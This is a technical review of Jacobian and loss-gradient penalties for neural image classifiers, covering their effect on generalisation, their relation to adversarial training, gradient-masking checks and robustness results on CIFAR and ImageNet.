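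The loss-gradient penalty shrinks once the network classifies an example confidently, so it may interfere less with fitting a large dataset. The per-layer penalty of Sokolić and colleagues acts on softmax probabilities and shrinks in a similar way. It raised accuracy on the full augmented CIFAR-10 dataset from 93.34% to 94.32%. The penalty on the logits doesn't shrink as the network grows confident, which may be why it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.4 points for Hoffman and colleagues.

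### Does low sensitivity predict accuracy?

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) studied networks trained without a Jacobian penalty. They varied the depth, width, activation function, optimiser and other settings of fully connected networks. Their main comparison kept only networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10 alone. Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap.

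In pairs of networks that differed in only one respect, each of these changes reduced both the generalisation gap and the Jacobian norm: using correct labels instead of random ones, adding data augmentation, using ReLUs instead of a saturating activation, and training on small batches instead of the whole dataset at once.

This does not show that reducing the norm improves accuracy. Random labels, for instance, make a network more sensitive by forcing it to separate images that look alike, and also leave it nothing useful to learn. Sensitivity and poor accuracy would then occur together without one causing the other. Novak and colleagues did not train any network with a Jacobian penalty, which would have tested this directly.

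Novak and colleagues' measure also uses the softmax probabilities, whose derivatives depend on the logit gap. In the two-input classifier, the logits have the same Jacobian everywhere, but the gradient of the correct class's probability has length 0.0017 at the point (3, 1) and 1.25 at the boundary. A network with many test points near its boundaries will therefore have a large softmax Jacobian and probably more errors, even if its logits change slowly with the input. Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the logits, which Hoffman and colleagues penalise, predicted test performance less well.

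The measure can also fail for individual images. Most images with the largest norms were misclassified, but the network was confidently wrong about some images whose norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) found that sensitivity also correlates with test loss in convolutional networks, and that dropout lowers both. But even this correlation does not hold everywhere, since dropout raised both accuracy and the Jacobian norm in Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

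### How a stronger penalty turns harmful

A moderate penalty can remove sensitivity that the network does not need. Walker and colleagues explain this with a ReLU network that has no bias terms, so its logits at x are exactly J(x)x. Any part of J(x) perpendicular to x has no effect on the output at x, and the ordinary loss at that point does not directly penalise it.

Suppose x is (3, 0) and the logit gap has gradient (2, 5). The gap is 2 × 3 = 6, and the linear estimate of the margin is 6/√29, about 1.1. Changing the gradient to (2, 0) leaves the gap at 6 but raises the estimated margin to 3. After that, shortening the gradient also shrinks the gap, so a stronger penalty weakens the fit while the estimated margin stays at 3. In a real network, all the points share the same weights, so removing a gradient component that contributes nothing to the gap at one image may damage the fit at another.

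Varga and colleagues illustrated both effects by fitting a network to 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x). The best penalty strength cut the squared error on new points to a tenth of its value with no penalty. A penalty ten times stronger raised the error to 4.5 times that value, because it made the network too flat to follow the steep parts of the curve.

Varga and colleagues used the same experiment to check whether a network might be flat at the training points and steep between them. They confirmed that their network could represent this shape by training it on pairs of nearby points with equal values. With the penalty, however, it learned a curve that was smooth everywhere. This is encouraging, but the experiment's 100 points covered a short line densely. Images are spread far more thinly, so Sokolić and colleagues' networks might have small Jacobians at the training images but not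 elsewhere.

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly. In one of Varga and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as the strength of the loss-gradient penalty increased to about 20, then collapsed, regardless of the amount of weight decay. The collapse that Walker and colleagues saw when J reached zero also happened only with a very strong penalty. With weaker penalties, the norm of J grew during training.

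#### Speed and direction

Recent work by Walker and colleagues suggests that the penalty can also speed up learning. They studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. Their version of the penalty cut the average time to reach a set level of performance from 2,070 passes through the data to 329 on MNIST, and from 2,000 to 101 on a task about whether a sum is odd or even. Networks trained with the penalty reached the target sooner on all five tasks, each run from ten starting points. The ordinary networks also reached it in every run, so the experiment shows that the penalty made networks generalise earlier but doesn't show that it raised their final accuracy.

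The theory behind the method is less informative about unseen data. In the optimal networks described by Walker and colleagues' theorem, the rows of the Jacobian J all point along the training input, so each training example acts as a separate template. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a network recognises new examples.

Work on image generators also suggests that the direction of the penalty matters as well as its strength. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) studies networks that produce images by removing noise. At one setting, a penalty along random directions made the images worse, which the paper attributes to damping useful directions. The best results came from combining random damping with a term that strengthens the response along directions useful for reconstructing real images. A Frobenius penalty on a classifier does not distinguish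 useful directions from others, so only the classification loss can preserve the useful ones.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a penalty strong enough to ruin clean accuracy also ruins robust accuracy. Walker and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input, which is perfectly stable but useless. They confuse stability with robust accuracy, because with ten equally common classes this classifier has a robust accuracy of only 10%.

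The serious argument for a conflict between robustness and accuracy is that small changes to the input can easily disrupt some useful information. Walker and colleagues cite *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras and colleagues. To see how the conflict can arise, suppose the label is 1 or −1, and one input equals the label 95% of the time. Another 100 inputs each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The sign of their sum matches the label 99.9% of the time, but an adversary who can shift each input by 0.6 can reverse the sign of their expected value and cut accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first input keeps its 95% accuracy under the same attack.

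The conflict depends on how one measures the perturbation. The average point is a Euclidean distance of about 3 from the boundary of the classifier that adds up the weak inputs, but only 1 from the boundary of the other classifier. For the same average logit gap, the first classifier's Jacobian penalty is nine times lower, so the penalty would favour it. This classifier is more accurate and more robust in Euclidean distance, but it fails completely when the adversary can make a small change to every input.

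If the classes are far enough apart, a network can be robust without losing accuracy on clean data. On Frei and colleagues' clustered data, for example, the network with one unit per cluster is robust and loses no accuracy, but it is hard to reach by training.

In practice, modest penalties have sometimes improved both accuracy and margins. On CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes moved the decision boundaries farther from the data without losing accuracy, but the penalty strength that gave the largest average distance lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. On ImageNet, robust networks are still substantially less accurate on clean data than standard networks.

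In 2026, Walker and colleagues got mixed results with kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. They changed the starting point of training to encourage sensitivity along the training inputs, without using a Jacobian penalty. On one collection of tabular datasets, clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, while the share of correct predictions that an attack could overturn fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. On a second collection of 51 tasks, they tuned the strength of the change separately for each task. The change lowered validation error on 17 tasks, by 5.3% on average, but the true gain is somewhat smaller because they chose the strength by validation error. On the other 34 tasks, the unmodified method was best.

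## How well does the penalty protect against adversarial attack?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks, so it is the natural benchmark for a penalty. Each training step usually runs a few iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a perturbation that raises the loss on each image, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The search makes training several times slower. A gradient penalty needs no search, and for very small perturbations the two methods are nearly equivalent.

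### From the worst perturbation to a gradient penalty

Let ℓ(x) be the loss at an image x, and suppose an adversary can change each pixel by at most ε. For a small perturbation v,

$$\ell(x+v) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The adversary can choose each v_i separately. The best choice is ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative, which is the FGSM perturbation. Every pixel then adds ε times the absolute value of its derivative, and therefore

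$$\max_{|v_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+v) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1,$$

where the L1 norm, marked by the subscript 1, is the sum of the absolute values. To first order, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a loss-gradient penalty of strength ε. If the adversary's limit applies to Euclidean distance instead, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the penalty is ε times the gradient's length. Finlay and Oberman give a formula that covers both cases, although they print the reciprocal of the size limit where the limit itself should stand.

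The approximation can fail even when the network is exactly linear, because cross-entropy is curved. In the two-input classifier, the point (3, 1) has a logit gap of 8, and changing each coordinate by ε can lower the gap by 7ε:

| ε | First-order estimate of the rise in loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000023 | 0.000024 |
| 0.1 | 0.00023 | 0.00034 |
| 0.5 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.31 |

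The boundary is 1.14 away by this measure. At ε = 1 the perturbed point has almost reached it, but the estimate is more than a hundred times too small. Adversarial training accounts for how close the perturbed point is to the boundary because it computes the loss there, while a loss-gradient penalty at (3, 1) barely reflects it.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove an exact link between adversarial training and operator norms of the Jacobian J. The (p, q) operator norm of J is the largest change in the logits, measured in the q-norm, that an input perturbation with a p-norm of 1 can cause. If both norms are Euclidean, this is the spectral norm.

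The theorem says that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the (p, q) norm of J at each training input, under these conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, and all the permitted perturbations stay within the tile that contains the training input.
- The attack is projected gradient ascent, in the limit of infinitely large steps before each projection.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean logits and the perturbed logits, measured with norm q.
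- Each of the two norms is the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length or the largest absolute value.

Within a tile, a perturbation v changes the logits by exactly Jv. In the Euclidean case, which is the simplest, the largest change for a perturbation of length ε is therefore ε times the spectral norm of J. Each step of the attack multiplies the current perturbation by J and then by the transpose of J, and rescales the result. This is power iteration, which Yoshida and Miyato also used to find the spectral norm of a layer's weights.

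Two of the theorem's conditions are far from normal practice. Ordinary adversarial training uses perturbations that raise the cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover, and these perturbations usually cross many tiles. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately wherever J stays roughly constant. J was a good approximation in their trained networks across the range of perturbations used in training, but not in an ordinary network.

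They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network. They set the strength of each penalty so that clean accuracy matched that of adversarial training. Under a ten-step attack, networks with a spectral penalty on J were as robust as the adversarially trained ones, while Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the layers' weights gave hardly any protection. This strongly supports penalising the function near the data instead of the weights. However, the spectral penalty on J saves no time over adversarial training, because finding the spectral norm takes as many passes through the network as the attack does.

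Roth and colleagues expect the Frobenius norm to protect less well than the spectral norm, though they did not test this. (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the Jacobian's squared stretching factors, although they describe it as the sum of the factors themselves.) Suppose one Jacobian stretches a single direction by 3 and all others by 0, while another stretches two directions by 2.5 each and all others by 0. The usual Jacobian penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, which is 9 for the first and 12.5 for the second. It therefore favours the first, although an adversary can do more damage to a network with that Jacobian.

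Their objection to loss-gradient penalties is less convincing. They point out that one backward pass generally fails to find the direction that J stretches most. But an adversary needs to change the order of the logits, not to move them as far as possible. When both logits of the two-input classifier include the extra term 10x₁, the direction that J stretches most lowers the gap between them by only 3.1 per unit of distance, while the direction given by the loss gradient lowers it by 5.

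### Early tests of the loss-gradient penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks with a loss-gradient penalty on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They made FGSM examples for each network and tested every network on every set of examples. On examples made for other networks, the penalised networks were generally more accurate than adversarially trained ones when the perturbation was larger than 0.3, the size used in adversarial training.

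The penalised networks did much worse on adversarial examples made for them than on examples transferred from other networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez write that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the network's own weights. These attacks matter more than transferred ones because robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation within the limit. The paper still concludes that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training, but its adversarial training used only FGSM, a weak baseline by later standards.

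A small study with 11 people was more encouraging. Participants saw MNIST digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different digit. They agreed with the new classification for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network, but only 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary one. Attacks on the penalised network apparently had to change what the image showed more often, as one would expect if its margins were wider.

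Finlay and Oberman ran a much harder test on CIFAR-10. They attacked 1,000 images with four methods, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The penalty was on the squared L1 norm, to match attacks that limit the change to each pixel:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
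| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial, up to 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

The paper puts adversarial training's lead over the penalty at about 5%. At a perturbation size of 8/255, that is right for the network trained on the smaller perturbations, but the best adversarially trained network led by 12.7 points. That network also lost more clean accuracy, and the stronger penalty outperformed it at 2/255.

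For attacks measured by Euclidean distance, however, a strong Euclidean penalty did better than the stronger adversarial training. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81 with the penalty and 0.74 with the adversarial training. This comparison is biased towards the penalty, because the adversarial training had used the other measure of distance. The penalised network's clean accuracy was also 4 points lower.

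On ImageNet, the penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) from 9.8% to 47.2% under perturbations of 2/255. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1%. Finlay and Oberman did not compare these results with an adversarially trained ImageNet network, because training one would have taken too long.

### When small gradients hide a weakness

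Researchers have good reason to distrust any defence that works by making gradients small. The FGSM and PGD attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless (gradient masking), even if an adversarial example remains close to the input.

The one-input network with a kink shows how this can happen. Suppose its logit gap were changed to stay exactly flat up to x = 0.5 and then fall steeply, crossing zero at x = 0.6. The gradient at the training point x = 0 would be zero, so PGD starting there would never move. Random guesses within 0.7 of that point would find an error about once in 14 tries.

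Ross and Doshi-Velez found a real case in defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier one. On two of their datasets, the distilled network's loss gradients were so close to zero that FGSM left the images unchanged. The network therefore looked robust, but on adversarial examples made for other networks it did no better than an undefended network, and often worse.

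A loss-gradient penalty is especially open to suspicion, because larger logits reduce it on well-classified images without moving any boundary.

 To check for gradient masking, researchers can follow a checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives its main points: adapt the attack to the defence, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has converged. In practice, researchers look for these warning signs:

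- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than PGD.
- Examples made for another network succeed more often than examples made for the network itself.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation.

AutoAttack includes several of these checks. Its two versions of PGD use different losses, its third attack searches for the nearest decision boundary, and its fourth, Square Attack, needs only the network's outputs. Using different attacks matters even when a defence is sound. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but another attack found a smaller one for a significant share of them, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

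### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties lagged well behind adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, nearly closed the gap with a penalty taken almost directly from the first-order formula:

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = 4/255.$$

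ε is divided by 0.225 because the network receives pixel values rescaled by that amount. Relative to the loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as in the formula. It is computed by double backpropagation, on unperturbed images only.

The network was a Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer. Both the penalty and adversarial training started from the same kind of pretrained network and ran for 100 passes through ImageNet. The adversarial training used three PGD steps. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack:

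| Training method | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time, with slightly higher clean accuracy. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

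Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for gradient masking. The penalised network's accuracy was 54% under PGD with 100 steps and 63.59% on examples made for the adversarially trained network, so the attack using the penalised network's own gradients was more effective. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding further attacks lowered it by 0.08. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbations grew. A stronger attack might still exist, but there is little sign that gradient masking makes this network look more robust than it is.

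On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and perturbations of 8/255, robust accuracy was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalised network was much more accurate on clean images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%. This comparison is less reliable because the paper labels the adversarial training with a perturbation size of 4, half the size used in the test. If the label is right, training at the full size might have increased adversarial training's lead in robust accuracy.

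These experiments penalised the gradient of the loss rather than the Jacobian of the logits. The loss gradient usually shrinks once a network is confident. The training recipe may have prevented this, because it blended pairs of images and their labels and set the target for the correct class below 100%, both of which discourage extreme confidence.

### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of their success to smooth activation functions. Swin transformers use the GELU, a smooth curve that is close to the ReLU for large inputs but bends gradually around zero. To isolate its effect, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or with a similar curve called the SiLU, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained each version with the same recipe:

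| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust at 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 1 percentage point under adversarial training and by 23 points under the penalty. The ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed under the penalty, so the problem was a failure to train rather than gradient masking.

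The likely cause is the problem Varga and colleagues had pointed out, that with ReLUs the penalty gives the offsets no gradient and jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In a unit that computes φ(wx + b), the slope changes with the offset b at the rate wφ″(wx + b), where φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. With a GELU, φ″ is positive around zero, so the penalty gives the offset a gradient there, and training can adjust the offset gradually.

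However, Varga and colleagues saw no harm from the jumps, and Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks. The ResNet-50 result therefore shows only that a gradient penalty fails with ReLUs under a particular training recipe, at the strength needed to rival adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that smooth networks collapsed in the same way if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes.

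An activation can be too smooth for the best robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation bends in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU's is 0.5, so the best activations bent more sharply than SiLU. They ran each setting once and did not test gradient penalties. Since the second derivative φ″ directly enters a gradient penalty's updates, the best value for a gradient penalty could be quite different.

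### Why the gap grows with the perturbation

On ImageNet, adversarial training beat the penalty by 0.4 points at perturbations of 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The gap kept growing at larger sizes but stayed below 10 points under PGD. The gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may be small partly because the adversarially trained baseline had trained on perturbations of 4/255, and it might have done better at the smaller sizes if it had trained on those.

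Curvature of the loss would produce the same pattern. In Finlay and Oberman's bound on the rise in loss, doubling the perturbation doubles the gradient's contribution but quadruples the curvature's. A penalty on the gradient alone does not limit the curvature, while adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbed image, whether the gradient or the curvature raised it.

Measurements at the clean images do not show the difference, however. The average gradient length was 0.31 for both robust networks, and the average curvature was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The ordinary network had an average gradient length of 28.7 and an average curvature of about a million. So the penalty also greatly reduced the curvature, even though it does not measure it.

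Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the penalised network with the adversarially trained one along the straight line from each of 1,000 images to an adversarial example. Close to the image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further along, its gradient grew faster than the adversarially trained network's, its curvature rose sharply relative to its gradient, and its loss became higher. The researchers suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images.

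One remedy is to penalise the gradient at other points. Adding random noise to the images before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead briefly continued training the adversarially trained network with the penalty on adversarial images, its robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%. But this method requires searching for adversarial images, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

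Training on FGSM examples takes less compute than training on PGD examples and matches the L1 penalty to first order, but it can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. After 57 passes through ImageNet, an FGSM-trained Swin-B was 52% accurate under FGSM but only 9.78% accurate under PGD with 100 steps. The penalised network did not show this collapse. One likely reason is that FGSM training checks the loss only at the end of a single step, so the network can learn to be right there and wrong in between, whereas the penalty measures the slope at the image itself.

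The direction of the gradient also matters. In a separate experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align the gradients of its logits with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. The model reached 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.80% clean accuracy. A Frobenius penalty cannot directly produce this alignment, because it depends only on the size of the gradients.

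### Which norm should the penalty use?

The first-order formula implies that the penalty's norm should match the attack. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 colour values. If the loss gradient has a Euclidean length of 1, its L1 norm is 1 when a single value carries all the sensitivity, and 388 when every value shares it equally. A Euclidean penalty is the same for both gradients, but an adversary who can change every value slightly gains 388 times as much from the second. The Frobenius norm also ignores how sensitivity is spread across the values, so one would expect the usual Jacobian penalty to do better against attacks measured by Euclidean distance.

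*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares penalties on four norms of the logits' Jacobian: the Frobenius, spectral, infinity and two-to-infinity norms. The paper arranges the Jacobian with one row for each input value. The infinity norm is then the largest sum of absolute entries in any row, and the two-to-infinity norm is the largest Euclidean length of any row, so both depend on the single most influential input value.

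The experiments used a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with three runs per setting. On TinyImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.7% with the Frobenius norm, 20.0% with the spectral norm, 19.7% with the infinity norm and 23.4% with the two-to-infinity norm. On CIFAR-100, it was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius norm and 14.5% with the two-to-infinity norm.

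The two-to-infinity norm's lead is hard to explain by theory. Under Roth and colleagues' theorem, penalising this norm corresponds to adversarial training against perturbations with a limited total change, summed over all input values, but the tests limited the change to each value.

The attacks were also very weak. PGD took two steps, with changes of at most 2/255, and left the undefended networks with some accuracy. On ImageNet, AutoAttack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero with changes half that size. Differences of one to three points under a two-step attack might disappear under a stronger one, so this comparison does not show which norm protects best.

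### Where gradient penalties stand

Adversarial training still gives higher robust accuracy than the penalty. In 2024 the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 was 59.56%, from an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of the Swin-B used in the penalty experiments. The penalised Swin-B reached 51.58%, which is 8 points lower, and a bit more than half of that difference remains when both methods use the same network.

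On CIFAR-100, the 20th-ranked network on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 65.93% clean accuracy and 31.15% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of about 8/255. Five of the next six entries have "adversarial training" in their titles. The best Jacobian penalty in the 2025 comparison kept 14.5% accuracy on the same dataset, against a far weaker attack with perturbations a quarter of the size. Its network was smaller, and the comparison aimed for clean accuracy as well as robustness, but penalties of that strength are not a substitute for adversarial training.

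The evidence for the Frobenius penalty on logits is weaker than for the loss-gradient penalty. Hoffman and colleagues and Jakubovitz and Giryes showed that it increases the size of the perturbation an attack needs, but their experiments predate AutoAttack. Walker and colleagues used AutoAttack in 2025, but on networks trained with only 1,024 images. None of these experiments matches the ImageNet test of the loss-gradient penalty in both scale and strength of attack.

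Researchers are still looking for ways to get the effect of adversarial training with less computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search for adversarial perturbations with a penalty on a few sensitive input directions, which it recalculates at each step without differentiating with respect to the input. For inputs with 784 components, removing seven such directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. The method takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, slightly less than adversarial training with three steps and 8.7 times less than with 40. It is designed for perturbations that are small relative to the image, and multi-step adversarial training does substantially better against large ones.
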